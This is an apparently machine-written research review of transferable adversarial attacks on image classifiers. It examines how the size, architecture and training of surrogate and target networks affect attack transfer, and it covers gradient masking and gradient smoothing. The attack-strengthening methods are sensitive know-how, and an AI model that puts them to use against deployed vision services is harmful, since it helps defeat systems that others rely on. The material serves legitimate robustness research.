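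As the networks got wider, the median input gradient shrank on all three datasets, and the networks became more resistant to the one-step attack and PGD. They did not become more resistant to the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation by optimising a different objective from the training loss. Sun and colleagues conclude that added capacity does not bring real robustness. The attacks are not matched in strength, because the version of the Carlini-Wagner attack they used measures the Euclidean length of the perturbation, while the other two limit the change to each pixel.

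Kurakin and colleagues had found a different pattern when they varied the width of Inception v3 and attacked it directly. Normally trained networks were most robust at an intermediate width. Adversarially trained networks became more accurate on one-step attacks as width increased, and at twice the normal width they were nearly as accurate on these attacks as on clean images. Their accuracy on iterated attacks also tended to increase with width, with some exceptions, but remained clearly below their accuracy on clean images.

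A network can have small gradients without being hard to fool. Take a classifier with two classes, where $z$ is the score for the correct class and $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the probability the classifier gives it. The usual training loss is $J = -\log p$, and its input gradient is

$$\nabla_x J = -(1-p)\,\nabla_x z$$

If the score for an image is 4, then $1-p$ is about 0.018. Multiplying every score by 3 raises this score to 12 and lowers $1-p$ to about 0.000006. The gradient of the score becomes three times as large, but the gradient of the loss becomes almost a thousand times smaller. Rescaling the scores doesn't change the classifier's answers or the perturbations that change them.

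The first-order formula predicts a much weaker attack here because it treats the loss as a straight line, when the loss is almost flat near the image and rises steeply closer to the decision boundary. An attack that uses only the signs of the gradient doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so in principle it can still find the right direction. But at a score of about 18, a computer working in single precision rounds $p$ to 1 and the gradient to exactly zero, so the attack has no signs to follow. Researchers call this kind of failure gradient masking. The Carlini-Wagner attack usually avoids it by using the scores instead of the probabilities.

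Sun and colleagues found evidence of this mechanism in another experiment, where networks trained on more data became more confident and had smaller gradients. They regard the resulting robustness as real once there is enough data. Because their training involved no complex defence, they argue that the shrinking gradients are not a form of masking. They did not report confidence for networks of different widths, so saturation is only a plausible reason why the wider networks had smaller gradients.

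Gradient masking does not protect a target from transferred attacks the way it does from direct ones, because the attacker never uses the target's gradients. A transferred attack therefore sometimes beats a direct one, which is a common sign of masking. The CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues include two clear cases. A direct one-step attack reduced the normally trained wide network to 32.7% accuracy, while a one-step attack built on a separately trained copy reduced it to 21.3%. The wide network trained on one-step attacks reached 95.1% accuracy under a direct one-step attack, higher than its 90.3% on clean images, but one-step attacks from a normally trained wide network reduced it to 53.7%.

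The second case also reflects what Kurakin and colleagues call label leaking. A network trained on one-step attacks can learn to recognise the pattern its own gradient leaves in an image, which reveals the correct label. Attacks from another network carry a different pattern. In both cases, a one-step direct attack would make the wide network look safer against transfer than it was.

Small gradients do protect against transferred attacks when the function is flat throughout the perturbation budget, not just at the original image. For example, the strongly regularised digit classifiers of Demontis and colleagues resisted both direct and transferred attacks better. Sun and colleagues did not test transfer. They inferred that wider networks resist it from their results on gradient attacks and from earlier work showing that such attacks transfer more easily than Carlini-Wagner attacks. A smaller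 median gradient is not enough to support that inference, because gradient masking also produces one.

### Fixed surrogates on ImageNet

A larger matrix gives better evidence for a target effect. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) compares three kinds of classifier. Vision transformers (ViTs) divide an image into square patches and process them as a sequence. ResNets are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Big Transfer models (BiT) are ResNets pre-trained on a much larger collection of photographs.

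For each pair of surrogate and target, they attacked 1,000 images that both models classified correctly, with a budget of about 16/255. They ran three attacks and reported the highest of the three transfer rates, each calculated over all 1,000 images. The table shows how often attacks from the smallest model of each kind fooled the smaller and larger targets of the other kinds.

| Surrogate | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | BiT-50x1 | BiT-152x4 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
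|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ViT-B/16** | – | – | 40.8% | 27.4% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
| **BiT-50x1** | 9.8% | 8.4% | – | – | 24.7% | 18.7% |
| **ResNet-50** | 23.8% | 18.8% | 55.3% | 24.4% | – | – |

The larger target was harder to fool in all 14 comparisons where the surrogate comes from a different kind of network, including those with the larger surrogates. Some gaps are small, and with 1,000 images and transfer rates near 20%, a difference of up to about 3.5 points could easily be due to chance. The 14 comparisons also reuse three pairs of targets, so they are weaker evidence than 14 independent ones would be.

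The biggest gap is between the two BiT models, which differ in both depth and width. BiT-50x1 has 50 layers, while BiT-152x4 has 152 layers and is four times as wide. The one-step direct attack again makes size look more protective than it is. It left BiT-50x1 with 28.7% accuracy and BiT-152x4 with 60.9%, but PGD reduced both to zero.

The pattern is less clear on CIFAR-10. Attacks from BiT models and ResNets again fooled the larger vision transformer less often than the smaller one (5 to 14% against 8 to 20%). But attacks from all six surrogates of other kinds fooled ResNet-164 slightly more often than ResNet-56, by 0.1 to 2.3 percentage points. Attacks from ResNets fooled the larger BiT model much less often than the smaller one (about 11% against 22%), while attacks from the pure vision transformers fooled it slightly more often.

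An exception on ImageNet again suggests that the distance between surrogate and target matters. Attacks from a third vision transformer, a ViT-L/16 that takes 512 by 512 pixel images, fooled the ordinary ViT-L/16 43.4% of the time and the smaller ViT-B/16 only 28.0%. The larger target was more vulnerable to attacks from a surrogate of its own design and size, much as the wide CIFAR-10 networks often were to attacks from wide surrogates.

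Kurakin and colleagues also found less transfer to a bigger target. They built iterated attacks on three versions of Inception v3 and tested them on Inception v4, a deeper and larger successor. Of the images that fooled the surrogate, 30 to 33% also fooled Inception v4, compared with 40 to 46% for the other versions of Inception v3. Inception v4 also has a different design, which alone could explain the drop.

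### Small surrogates against larger targets

*Defense That Attacks* tests whether an attacker with only small models can fool big ones. Its four surrogate architectures, DenseNet121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny/16, have between 3.5 and 8.1 million parameters. The sixteen targets are normally trained and adversarially trained versions of eight architectures. Seven of the eight are larger than every surrogate. The other, MobileNetV3-Large, has 5.5 million parameters, fewer than DenseNet121 and ViT-Tiny.

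The MIG attack averages the surrogate's gradients over copies of the image that range from black to full brightness, and carries momentum from one step to the next. The perturbation budget was 16/255, and the test set had 2,000 images, two from each ImageNet class. Each cell below is the average target accuracy over 32 surrogate-target pairs.

| Surrogate ↓ / Target → | Normally trained | Adversarially trained |
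|---|---|---|
| **Normally trained** | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| **Adversarially trained** | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Attacks from small surrogates greatly reduced the accuracy of both normally trained targets, whose clean accuracy averaged 78.3%, and adversarially trained ones, whose clean accuracy averaged 64.3%. For example, attacks from EfficientNet-B0 (5.3 million parameters) cut the accuracy of the normally trained EfficientNet-B7 (66.7 million) from 76.2% to 14.4%.

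Adversarial training helped the target only when the surrogate had normal training. When both had adversarial training, the targets kept just a fifth of their clean accuracy. The proposed explanation is that adversarially trained networks rely on similar features, such as the shape of an animal's head and body, while normally trained ones rely more on textures particular to each network. The evidence is mainly maps of which pixels influence the two versions of DenseNet121 and a few similar networks. The adversarial training used a budget of only 2/255, an eighth of the attack's, so the result may not hold for targets trained against stronger attacks.

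The effect of size is hard to isolate in the results for individual targets. The next table gives the share of clean accuracy that each target kept under attack, averaged over the four normally trained surrogates.

| Target | Parameters | Share kept, normally trained | Share kept, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Large | 5.5 million | 24% | 74% |
| DenseNet201 | 20.2 million | 28% | 72% |
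| ResNet152 | 60.4 million | 33% | 77% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 66.7 million | 39% | 70% |
| ViT-Base/16 | 86.6 million | 57% | 78% |
| ResNetRS152 | 86.8 million | 44% | 76% |
| NASNetLarge | 88.9 million | 43% | 76% |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 119.0 million | 61% | 73% |

Among the normally trained targets, larger networks almost always resisted better. The rank correlation between parameter count and the share kept is 0.90 for these targets, but only 0.17 for adversarially trained versions of the same architectures. Both columns have the same parameter counts, so size alone cannot explain the trend among the normally trained targets.

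One possible explanation is how the networks were trained. The normally trained ones came from TensorFlow's library of ready-made models, whose developers had used different training recipes, generally better ones for newer designs. The adversarially trained convolutional networks all shared one recipe. Another possibility is that attacks from normally trained surrogates were too weak to show a difference among adversarially trained targets. Attacks from adversarially trained surrogates were much stronger, but the shares kept by adversarially trained targets still ranged only from 16% to 24%, with the smallest network keeping the least.

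The study shows that attacks from small models can work on large ones. It does not test attacks from large surrogates on small targets, and it does not vary the size of a target while keeping its design and training fixed. It therefore cannot show whether the same attacks would have worked better on smaller targets.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

A target's pre-training can matter more than its size. *Vision Transformers* (2025) tested adversarial patches (visible patterns that cover part of an image) built on convolutional networks. The targets included three Base-size vision transformers that have the same number of parameters and divide images into patches the same way. The adversarial patches fooled the model pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a collection much larger than standard ImageNet, 40.04% of the time. They fooled the model trained on standard ImageNet 66.40% of the time, and the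 model pre-trained with DINO, a method that needs no labels, 99.97% of the time.

Pre-training can also affect whether larger models are more robust. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) compared ViTs and ResNets of several sizes on a range of robustness benchmarks. When all the models were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, the ViTs gained no more robustness from added size than the ResNets did, which the paper attributes to too little pre-training data. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), which used direct attacks, found that size had little relation to robustness among normally trained models, while larger adversarially trained models were generally more robust. Pre-training on ImageNet-21k made ViTs more robust but made Swin, another transformer design, less robust.

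The surrogate and target can also increase in size together when the attacker uses a public pre-trained model to attack versions of it that others have fine-tuned for new tasks. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) tested this with small, base and large ViTs, all pre-trained in the same way. Averaged over four datasets, its attack succeeded on 93.07% of images for the small model, 88.25% for the base model and 75.25% for the large one. Another attack, NRDM, succeeded on 74.41%, 91.15% and 58.23%, in the same order. The large model was the hardest to attack with both methods, but NRDM succeeded more often on the base model than on the small one.

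*Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that transfer within a family of ViTs falls as the number of attention blocks increases, but this finding does not separate the effect of the target's size from that of the surrogate's. Recent benchmarks commonly fix the surrogate. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), for example, builds its attacks on ResNet-50 by default and tests them on its other models, but its purpose is to compare attack methods. To isolate the effect of the target's size, a benchmark would need a fixed surrogate and targets that differ in width or depth but share their design, pre-training data and training recipe.

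## How the size of the surrogate classifier matters

An attacker can choose the surrogate but not the target. To test whether attacks transfer better from larger surrogates, researchers fix the target, build the same attack on surrogates of several sizes, and compare the transfer rates. The first-order formula does not predict the result, because the surrogate's gradients could become more or less aligned with the target's as the surrogate grows. Some experiments found that attacks transfer best from small surrogates, some from the largest, and some from a size in between, while others found no difference.

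### Few parameters and few errors

Wu and colleagues attacked VGG-19 with adversarial examples built on a range of ImageNet classifiers, and compared each surrogate's success with its error rate on clean images and its number of parameters. They left out the other VGG networks because a surrogate that shares the target's design has an advantage unrelated to size. The perturbation budget was 15/255, and the attacks took either one step or 20. The surrogates that fooled VGG-19 most often had both a low error rate and few parameters, while those with a high error rate or many parameters did much worse. The same pattern appeared with other targets.

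Wu and colleagues suggest that accuracy affects transfer because accurate networks all approximate the true boundaries between classes, so their decision boundaries should resemble one another, while those of an inaccurate network lie elsewhere. They say they do not fully understand why attacks from larger networks transfer less well, but they advise attackers not to use deep surrogates.

Their plot doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of design, because some designs reach a low error rate with far fewer parameters than others. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) lists DenseNet-121 at 74.9% accuracy with 8.2 million parameters and VGG-16 at 71.5% with 138 million. If DenseNets make good surrogates because of how their layers connect, they will land in the favourable corner of the plot whether or not size matters.

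A second experiment by Wu and colleagues helps separate the two because it includes a smaller and a larger network of each of three designs. The table shows transfer rates for a five-step attack with the same budget of 15/255. The rates cover 5,000 images that every network classifies correctly, including those on which the attack failed to fool the surrogate. Pairs of the same design are blank because transfer within one family is a different question.

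| Surrogate ↓ / Target → | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | VGG-13 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-18** | – | – | 58.0% | 51.7% | 49.2% | 35.8% |
| **ResNet-101** | – | – | 41.6% | 40.0% | 46.9% | 43.2% |
| **DenseNet-121** | 63.8% | 50.7% | 58.7% | 57.8% | – | – |
| **DenseNet-161** | 56.3% | 54.6% | 56.0% | 55.9% | – | – |
| **VGG-13** | 26.8% | 10.8% | – | – | 15.9% | 11.7% |
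| **VGG-16** | 26.1% | 11.1% | – | – | 16.8% | 13.2% |

ResNet-18 was a better surrogate than ResNet-101 against three of the four targets, by as much as 16 points against VGG-13. ResNet-101 was better only against DenseNet-161, by 7 points. Similarly, DenseNet-121 was a better surrogate than DenseNet-161 against every target except ResNet-101. The larger surrogate was better only when the target was the larger network of another design, as expected if models of different sizes share fewer weaknesses. The two VGG networks are almost the same size, and their results never differ by more than 1.5 points.

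This crossover does not appear with the one-step attack. ResNet-18 beat ResNet-101 against all four targets, although its lead against DenseNet-161 was only 30.0% to 28.7%. DenseNet-121 beat DenseNet-161 against both ResNets and lost to it by a percentage point or less against the VGG networks.

The smaller ResNet also has an advantage in a longer attack of 100 steps. Attacks built on ResNet-34 fooled VGG-13 on 53.8% of images and VGG-19 on 49.1%, compared with 47.7% and 42.9% for attacks built on ResNet-152, which has more than four times as many layers. Against DenseNet-121 the two were almost equal, at 51.5% and 52.5%.

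The surrogate's architecture mattered much more than its size in these experiments. Averaged over each surrogate's four targets in the table, transfer rates were 58% and 56% for the two DenseNets, 49% and 43% for the two ResNets, and 16% and 17% for the two VGG networks. DenseNet-121 has the fewest parameters of the networks in the table and the VGG networks have the most, so ignoring architecture would make size appear to have a very strong effect.

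### The case of the VGG networks

Su and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about VGG. They tested all 306 ordered pairs of different models among 18 ImageNet classifiers, which ranged from a MobileNet with 0.5 million parameters to VGG-19 with 144 million. They built attacks from 1,000 images, leaving out those that the surrogate misclassified, and their results included attacks that had failed on the surrogate. Attacks from VGG-16 and VGG-19 transferred clearly better than those from any other model, for every attack method and for both untargeted and targeted attacks. Most attacks from the other networks transferred well only within their own family.

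Of the 18 models Su and colleagues compared, VGG-16 and VGG-19 were the best surrogates. They have the most parameters but fewer layers than any other model except AlexNet, so they are the largest by parameter count and among the smallest by depth. AlexNet is simpler still, with 8 layers, but it was a worse surrogate, possibly because its accuracy is only 56.9%. Su and colleagues suggest that VGG attacks transfer well because later designs built on VGG's plain stack of convolutions. They don't attribute the result to size.

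There are several possible reasons for the disagreement with Wu and colleagues, and neither paper tests them:

- The VGG networks of Wu and colleagues used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers during training. The original VGG design does not have it.
- The smallest budget for which Su and colleagues report a matrix of iterated attacks is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 26/255. Their largest is 0.3, or about 77/255. Wu and colleagues used 15/255.
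- The models of Su and colleagues take images of different sizes. When an attack went from a smaller input to a larger one, they added a white border around the picture. Going from 224 by 224 pixels to 299 by 299, the border fills 44% of the new image.

The border may have caused some errors in the untargeted tests, but it is less likely to explain the VGG networks' lead in the targeted tests, where the target must output one particular wrong label. The difference in budget does not fully explain that lead either, because VGG attacks transferred well at all three budgets that Su and colleagues used.

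The two studies show that the ranking of designs as surrogates can reverse from one set of published networks to another. A trend with surrogate size could reverse for the same reasons if it depends on comparing different designs.

### ResNets of three depths against commercial services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) ran the largest experiment on surrogate depth in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*. They sent attacked images to four commercial image-recognition services without knowing the size or design of the target models. They measured a surrogate's complexity by its layers and parameters, and criticised varying regularisation instead, as Demontis and colleagues had done.

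For object classification, they trained surrogates on ten ImageNet classes with about 500 images each. They used ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers, with and without pre-training on all of ImageNet. They trained each version on three kinds of data: the original images, randomly altered copies of them, or attacked images. They combined these 18 surrogates with nine attack methods, and added some VGG-16 and Inception v3 surrogates for a total of 180 settings. They attacked 200 images in each setting, or 36,000 in all, so the count appears to include attacks that failed on the surrogate.

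The services return several labels with confidence scores, and their labels differ from ImageNet's, so Mao and colleagues matched the two sets by hand. They counted an untargeted attack as a success if no sufficiently confident label fitted the correct class. They also counted how often the service gave the same wrong answer as the surrogate, which is the equivalent of a targeted success.

They repeated the experiment with the task of classifying faces as male or female, which three of the four services offered. They then fitted linear regressions to estimate how much each feature of a setting adds to the success rate when the other features stay the same. The table gives the estimated change in success rate, in percentage points, when a deeper network replaces ResNet-18.

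| Measure | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects: service gives a wrong answer | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Objects: service gives the surrogate's wrong answer | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Faces: woman labelled as a man | −0.9 | −1.9 |
| Faces: man labelled as a woman | −0.8 | −2.0 |

Depth made no measurable difference for objects, given standard errors of about 0.3 points. For faces, Mao and colleagues write that ResNet-18 was better than both deeper networks, which is right, although its advantage over ResNet-34 is small. The coefficient for ResNet-34 on the rate of women labelled as men, 0.009, has to be a loss given the table's other coefficients, even though it looks like a gain. In the regression that also lets depth interact with the type of training, the effect of ResNet-34 on this rate averages to a loss of about 1 point.

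For faces, the effect of depth also depended on training. In the same regression, a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary images without pre-training did 2.3 points worse than the matching ResNet-18 at getting women labelled as men. When both were adversarially trained, the ResNet-50 did about 1.2 points better.

Surrogate depth mattered far less than other choices. For objects, the choice of service explained 64.5% of the variation in untargeted success, and the attack method explained another 24%. Adding depth to the regression explained no further variation for objects and about 2 more percentage points for faces.

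The object task may have been a weak test of the surrogates, because many of the errors did not depend on the surrogate's gradients. Mao and colleagues tried moving every pixel up or down at random by a tenth of the full range, redrawing the noise up to 1,000 times until it fooled the surrogate. Between 16.5% and 39.1% of these images fooled the services, more than many gradient attacks achieved with the same limit per pixel. If random noise does this well, it is harder to detect any advantage from a surrogate with better-aligned gradients.

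The random perturbations worked because they changed every pixel by the maximum allowed amount. The success rate on the services correlated at more than 0.8 with the Euclidean length of the perturbation, but at most 0.41 with the largest change to any pixel. Two surrogates with the same limit per pixel can therefore produce attacks of unequal strength if an iterated attack makes larger changes with one than with the other. To isolate the effect of surrogate size, a comparison would have to match the Euclidean length as well as the limit per pixel.

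### A best depth in the middle

Mao and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer better from a surrogate of intermediate depth than from shallower or deeper ones. Two smaller experiments support this. In one, they replaced the commercial services with their own VGG-16 and attacked it using the three ResNets trained on the original images. Adversarial examples from ResNet-34 fooled VGG-16 more often than those from ResNet-18 (p = 0.028) or ResNet-50 (p = 0.035).

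These p-values are weaker evidence than they look. Correcting for two tests usually lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, and neither result meets it. The settings in the test are also not independent, because they reuse the same few trained networks with different attack methods. Katzir and Elovici found noticeable differences between two surrogates that differed only in their random starting weights, so a single unusually good ResNet-34 could produce the same pattern.

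The other experiment used the same four services, with pre-trained VGG networks of 11, 13, 16 and 19 layers as surrogates. Compared with VGG-11, the untargeted success rate was 7.8 points higher with VGG-16, but only 0.06 points higher with VGG-13 and 0.03 points lower with VGG-19. The standard error was 1.3 points, so VGG-16 was clearly better than the others.

It is hard to attribute VGG-16's advantage to depth. If success rose gradually with depth to a peak and then fell, VGG-13 and VGG-19 should have done at least slightly better than VGG-11, but all three did equally well. VGG-16 looks more like a single exceptional network. Parameter count doesn't explain the advantage well either, because it ranges only from about 132 million for VGG-11 to 144 million for VGG-19. Training several copies of each VGG network from different starting weights would show whether the advantage comes from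 VGG-16's depth or from the one copy tested.

Mao and colleagues also found evidence that a more accurate surrogate does not always make better attacks. Pre-training raised the surrogates' accuracy by about 5 percentage points. In object classification, it made attacks 2 points more likely to make the target give the same wrong answer as the surrogate, but 1.8 points less likely to make it give any wrong answer. None of ResNet-18, VGG-16 and Inception v3 was the best surrogate for every attack method.

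### An unclear counterexample

*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) also concludes that simple surrogates are not always the best choice. The researchers trained 72 classifiers, each to tell apart bikes and motorbikes, cats and dogs, or men and women. Half learned from images found through one search engine and half from images found through another, with varying class imbalance. The networks were ResNet-18 (11 million parameters), AlexNet (61 million) and VGG-11 (132 million).

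The analysis of surrogates uses the attack that transferred best overall, which is designed to survive small shifts of the image. Transfer was highest when surrogate and target had the same design. The largest network, VGG-11, was the easiest target for attacks from the other two designs. If complexity is measured by parameter count, this agrees with Demontis and colleagues' finding that complex targets are easier to fool.

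The evidence about surrogates is contradictory. Alecci and colleagues call ResNet-18, the smallest network, the most effective surrogate, but support this by saying that attacks from it had relatively low success rates. If it was the most effective, that fits the claim they dispute, while low success rates would fit their conclusion. They write at the end that no design was superior as a surrogate.

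The attacks also differed in strength. Alecci and colleagues chose the budget separately for each surrogate, from 0.01 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They picked the value that fooled that surrogate most often while keeping the image sufficiently similar to the original. A surrogate that is harder to fool may therefore have received a larger budget, which would make its attacks transfer better regardless of the direction of its gradients.

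### Measuring the direction alone

Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, address the problem of unequal strength. They use the surrogate only to choose a direction in which to change the image, then move along it until the target gives a wrong answer. The distance needed, averaged per pixel, is the distortion. They compare it with the distortion of two reference attacks. One is a direct attack with the target's weights. The other is a query attack, which has no surrogate and sends the target 2,000 images to see how it answers. If $d^{\text{direct}}$, $d^{\text{query}}$ and $d^{\text{transfer}}$ are the distortions of the three attacks, the score of a surrogate for one target is

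$$T = \frac{\sum_j \big(d_j^{\text{query}} - d_j^{\text{transfer}}\big)}{\sum_j \big(d_j^{\text{query}} - d_j^{\text{direct}}\big)}$$

where the sums run over the images. A surrogate as good as the target itself scores 1, and one that does no better than the query attack scores 0. For example, if the direct attack needs an average distortion of 0.2, the query attack 10 and the transfer attack 12, the score is −0.2.

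One study tested 48 ImageNet models as surrogates for one another, using three attack methods designed for transfer and 100 images that every model classified correctly. Its averages exclude surrogates with the same architecture as the target. An attacker who picked the surrogate at random scored −0.16, −0.12 and −0.72 with the three methods, which means that on average the attack did worse than one with no surrogate. An attacker who somehow knew the best surrogate for each image would have scored between 0.34 and 0.52.

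Maho and colleagues do not analyse the scores by size, but several of their examples count against a simple rule based on size. Attacks made on the distilled version of PiT-small, a vision transformer trained partly to imitate another network, transferred well to every target, and PiT-small is the larger of the two PiT sizes in the set. DPN-68b, the shallowest of the three DPN convolutional networks, was always a poor surrogate. EfficientNet-B0, a small network, was a better surrogate for MixNet-large than MixNet-medium was, even though MixNet-medium shares the target's design.

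These results are also among the few that cover vision transformers as surrogates, with six designs based wholly or partly on transformers, most in three sizes. Attacks built on one of them, ConViT, transferred very well to Twins, a transformer with a very different design. The good result for PiT-small may be due as much to distillation as to size, since Maho and colleagues single out the distilled version.

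The best surrogate also depends on the image. Even with many surrogates available, the one that was best overall for a target was the best choice for only about 60% of images. Maho and colleagues therefore choose a surrogate for each image using two measures. The first estimates how similar a surrogate is to the target by comparing the two models' outputs on 200 ordinary images. The second tests the attack on the attacker's own models and gives better scores to directions that fool them with little distortion.

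The table gives the average scores for the best of the three attack methods.

| How the attacker chooses the surrogate | Score |
|---|---|
| At random | −0.16 |
| By similarity to the target | 0.18 |
| By distortion on the attacker's other models | 0.38 |
| By both | 0.40 |
| Best possible choice for each image | 0.52 |

Neither measure uses the number of parameters. Testing on other models gave most of the available improvement without querying the target, so an attacker with a collection of models does not need a rule about surrogate size.

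### Training that outweighs size

A surrogate's training can matter as much as its architecture. In *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained versions of four small networks produced stronger attacks than normally trained versions with the same number of parameters. The paper warns that if many developers publish adversarially trained models, attackers will have access to unusually strong surrogates.

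The surrogate's stage of training also affects transfer. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) builds attacks on networks taken from partway through training, and reports better transfer than earlier methods that changed the attack instead of the surrogate. Of the architectures it tried, ResNet-18 gave the strongest transfer. It also found that the most dangerous surrogate was not one with the target's own architecture and training procedure, which researchers had treated as the worst case for the defender. A defender who tests a model only against attacks from such surrogates would therefore overestimate its safety.

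Comparisons of surrogate size can confuse the effect of size with the effect of training, because researchers usually compare fully trained networks. Networks of different sizes learn at different speeds, so two networks trained for the same number of passes through the data may be at different stages. A larger network may look like a poor surrogate because its training went further, and stopping it earlier might make it transfer as well as the smaller one.

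### Why a middle size can win

A network that is too small may not learn the task, and its gradients are then a poor guide to what other networks respond to. Mao and colleagues point out that the most complex neural network Demontis and colleagues used, which had two hidden layers, reached only about 15% accuracy on their ten-class object task, where guessing would give 10%. The same network was an excellent surrogate when the task was to tell an 8 from a 9. LeNet, the old design that made weak attacks on CIFAR-10, also had low accuracy.

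If the surrogate is too large, the attack may exploit details of its loss that other networks do not share. Researchers call this overfitting the attack to the surrogate.

The two problems together can produce a best size in the middle. As in the earlier model of regularised surrogates, treat the gradient as the sum of a shared part and an unrelated one. Let the part that all accurate networks share have length $c$, and the part peculiar to the surrogate, at right angles to it, have length $n$. The alignment between the surrogate's gradient and the shared direction is then

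$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2+n^2}}$$

The table shows how this changes for three surrogates with invented numbers.

| Surrogate | Shared part, $c$ | Peculiar part, $n$ | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 2 | 0.45 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Large | 2.2 | 4 | 0.48 |

A medium surrogate learns much more of what other accurate networks learn than a small one does. A large surrogate learns only a little more of this than a medium one, but twice as much that is peculiar to itself. The target also learns things peculiar to itself, but if these are unrelated to what is peculiar to the surrogates, they lower all three surrogates' alignment with the target by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged.

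On this account, the best size depends on the task. If even a very small network is accurate, moving from a small to a medium surrogate no longer helps, and the smallest should work best. Wu and colleagues found this on handwritten digits, where they report accuracies above 98% for all their networks and the shallowest made the best attacks. On ImageNet, ResNet-18 may already be accurate enough to be past the best size for many targets. The best size could be different with only ten classes and a few thousand training images, as in the object task of Mao and colleagues.

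Better training data or stronger regularisation could also move the peak in transfer success towards larger networks, by shrinking the model-specific part of their gradients. The same explanation can therefore fit results that favour small, medium or large surrogates, which makes it hard to refute without measuring the gradients.

Going from one attack step to five raised the transfer rate from ResNet-101 to DenseNet-161 by 14.5 points, from 28.7% to 43.2%, but raised the rate from ResNet-18 to the same target by only 5.8 points. Against VGG-13, ResNet-18 gained more than ResNet-101, 6.2 points compared with 2.7. If attacks on large surrogates overfit, extra steps should help transfer from ResNet-101 less than transfer from ResNet-18. The VGG-13 results fit that prediction, but the DenseNet-161 results don't. Five steps may be too few for overfitting to show, or ResNet-101 may share more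 with DenseNet-161 than with VGG-13.

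## Why perturbations can overfit to a large surrogate

If a surrogate's loss surface has many small bumps, its input gradient depends mostly on which side of a bump the image is on, so a tiny change to the image can greatly change the gradient's direction. Researchers call such a gradient noisy. A perturbation that follows it climbs the surrogate's bumps, which are in different places from another network's.

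This could explain why attacks from small surrogates sometimes transfer better, but only if larger networks have noisier gradients. If this explanation is right, removing the noise should also remove the small surrogates' advantage.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Wu and colleagues tested the idea by smoothing the surrogate's gradient. They reasoned that two accurate networks should have similar loss surfaces on a large scale, so the attacker needs the large-scale slope and not the local one. To estimate it, they add random noise to the image many times, compute the gradient for each noisy copy, and take the average:

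$$G_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\nabla_x J(x+\xi)\big] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_x J(x+\xi_i), \qquad \xi_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here $m$ is the number of copies and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise added to each pixel. The attack is the usual iterative one, except that $G_\sigma$ replaces the plain gradient.

The effect of the bumps differs from copy to copy and partly cancels, while the large-scale slope stays the same. In the simple model of surrogate size, a gradient has a shared part of length $c$ and a peculiar part of length $n$. If the peculiar part were pure noise that changed with every copy, averaging would raise the alignment with the shared direction to

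$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2+n^2/m}}$$

With 20 copies, alignment would rise from 0.48 to 0.93 for the hypothetical large surrogate and from 0.45 to 0.91 for the small one. In a real network, some of the surrogate's peculiarities are the same in every copy, so averaging cannot remove them.

Wu and colleagues checked the alignment on 5,000 images, with σ set to 15 on the scale from 0 to 255. They tested two surrogate-target pairs, VGG-13 to VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 to VGG-13. In both, the cosine similarity between the surrogate's averaged gradient and the target's gradient rose steadily with the number of copies.

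One experiment used a single image, with ResNet-34 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the target. It split ResNet-34's gradient into a component along the smoothed gradient and a component perpendicular to it. A small step along either component fooled ResNet-34. A small step along the smoothed gradient also fooled DenseNet-121, but even a large step along the perpendicular component did not.

Each attack used 100 gradient computations per image. The ordinary attack took 100 steps, and the smoothed attack took five steps with 20 copies each. The table gives the transfer rates before and after smoothing, with a perturbation budget of 15/255. The rates cover all attacked images, including those on which the attack failed to fool the surrogate.

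| Target | ResNet-34 surrogate | ResNet-152 surrogate | Lead of ResNet-152, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 53.8% → 74.8% | 47.7% → 71.1% | −6.1 → −3.7 |
| VGG-19 | 49.1% → 74.5% | 42.9% → 72.6% | −6.2 → −1.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 51.5% → 76.4% | 52.5% → 81.3% | +1.0 → +4.9 |

Smoothing helped ResNet-152 more than ResNet-34 against all three targets, as expected if the deeper network had the noisier gradient. It also helped VGG-19 more than VGG-13, although VGG-19 already transferred better without smoothing. Against the three networks of other designs, smoothing added 4 to 6 points more to VGG-19's transfer rate than to VGG-13's. These two networks have nearly the same number of parameters, so the difference seems to be related to depth.

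The extra gain is modest, and part of it may arise because a surrogate whose attacks fail more often has more room to improve. Against VGG-13, smoothing reduced the number of failed attacks by about 45% for both ResNets. Against DenseNet-121, it reduced them by 61% for ResNet-152 and 51% for ResNet-34. Wu and colleagues did not measure alignment for the ResNets, so there is no direct evidence that the deeper network's gradient improved more.

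The smoothed attack also took fewer steps, but this is unlikely to explain its success. In separate experiments with VGG-13 as the surrogate, the ordinary attack fooled DenseNet-121 on 15.9% of images with five steps and 24.1% with 100 steps, while the smoothed attack reached 49.2% with five steps. The ordinary attack's improvement with more steps does not fit the idea that every additional step increases overfitting.

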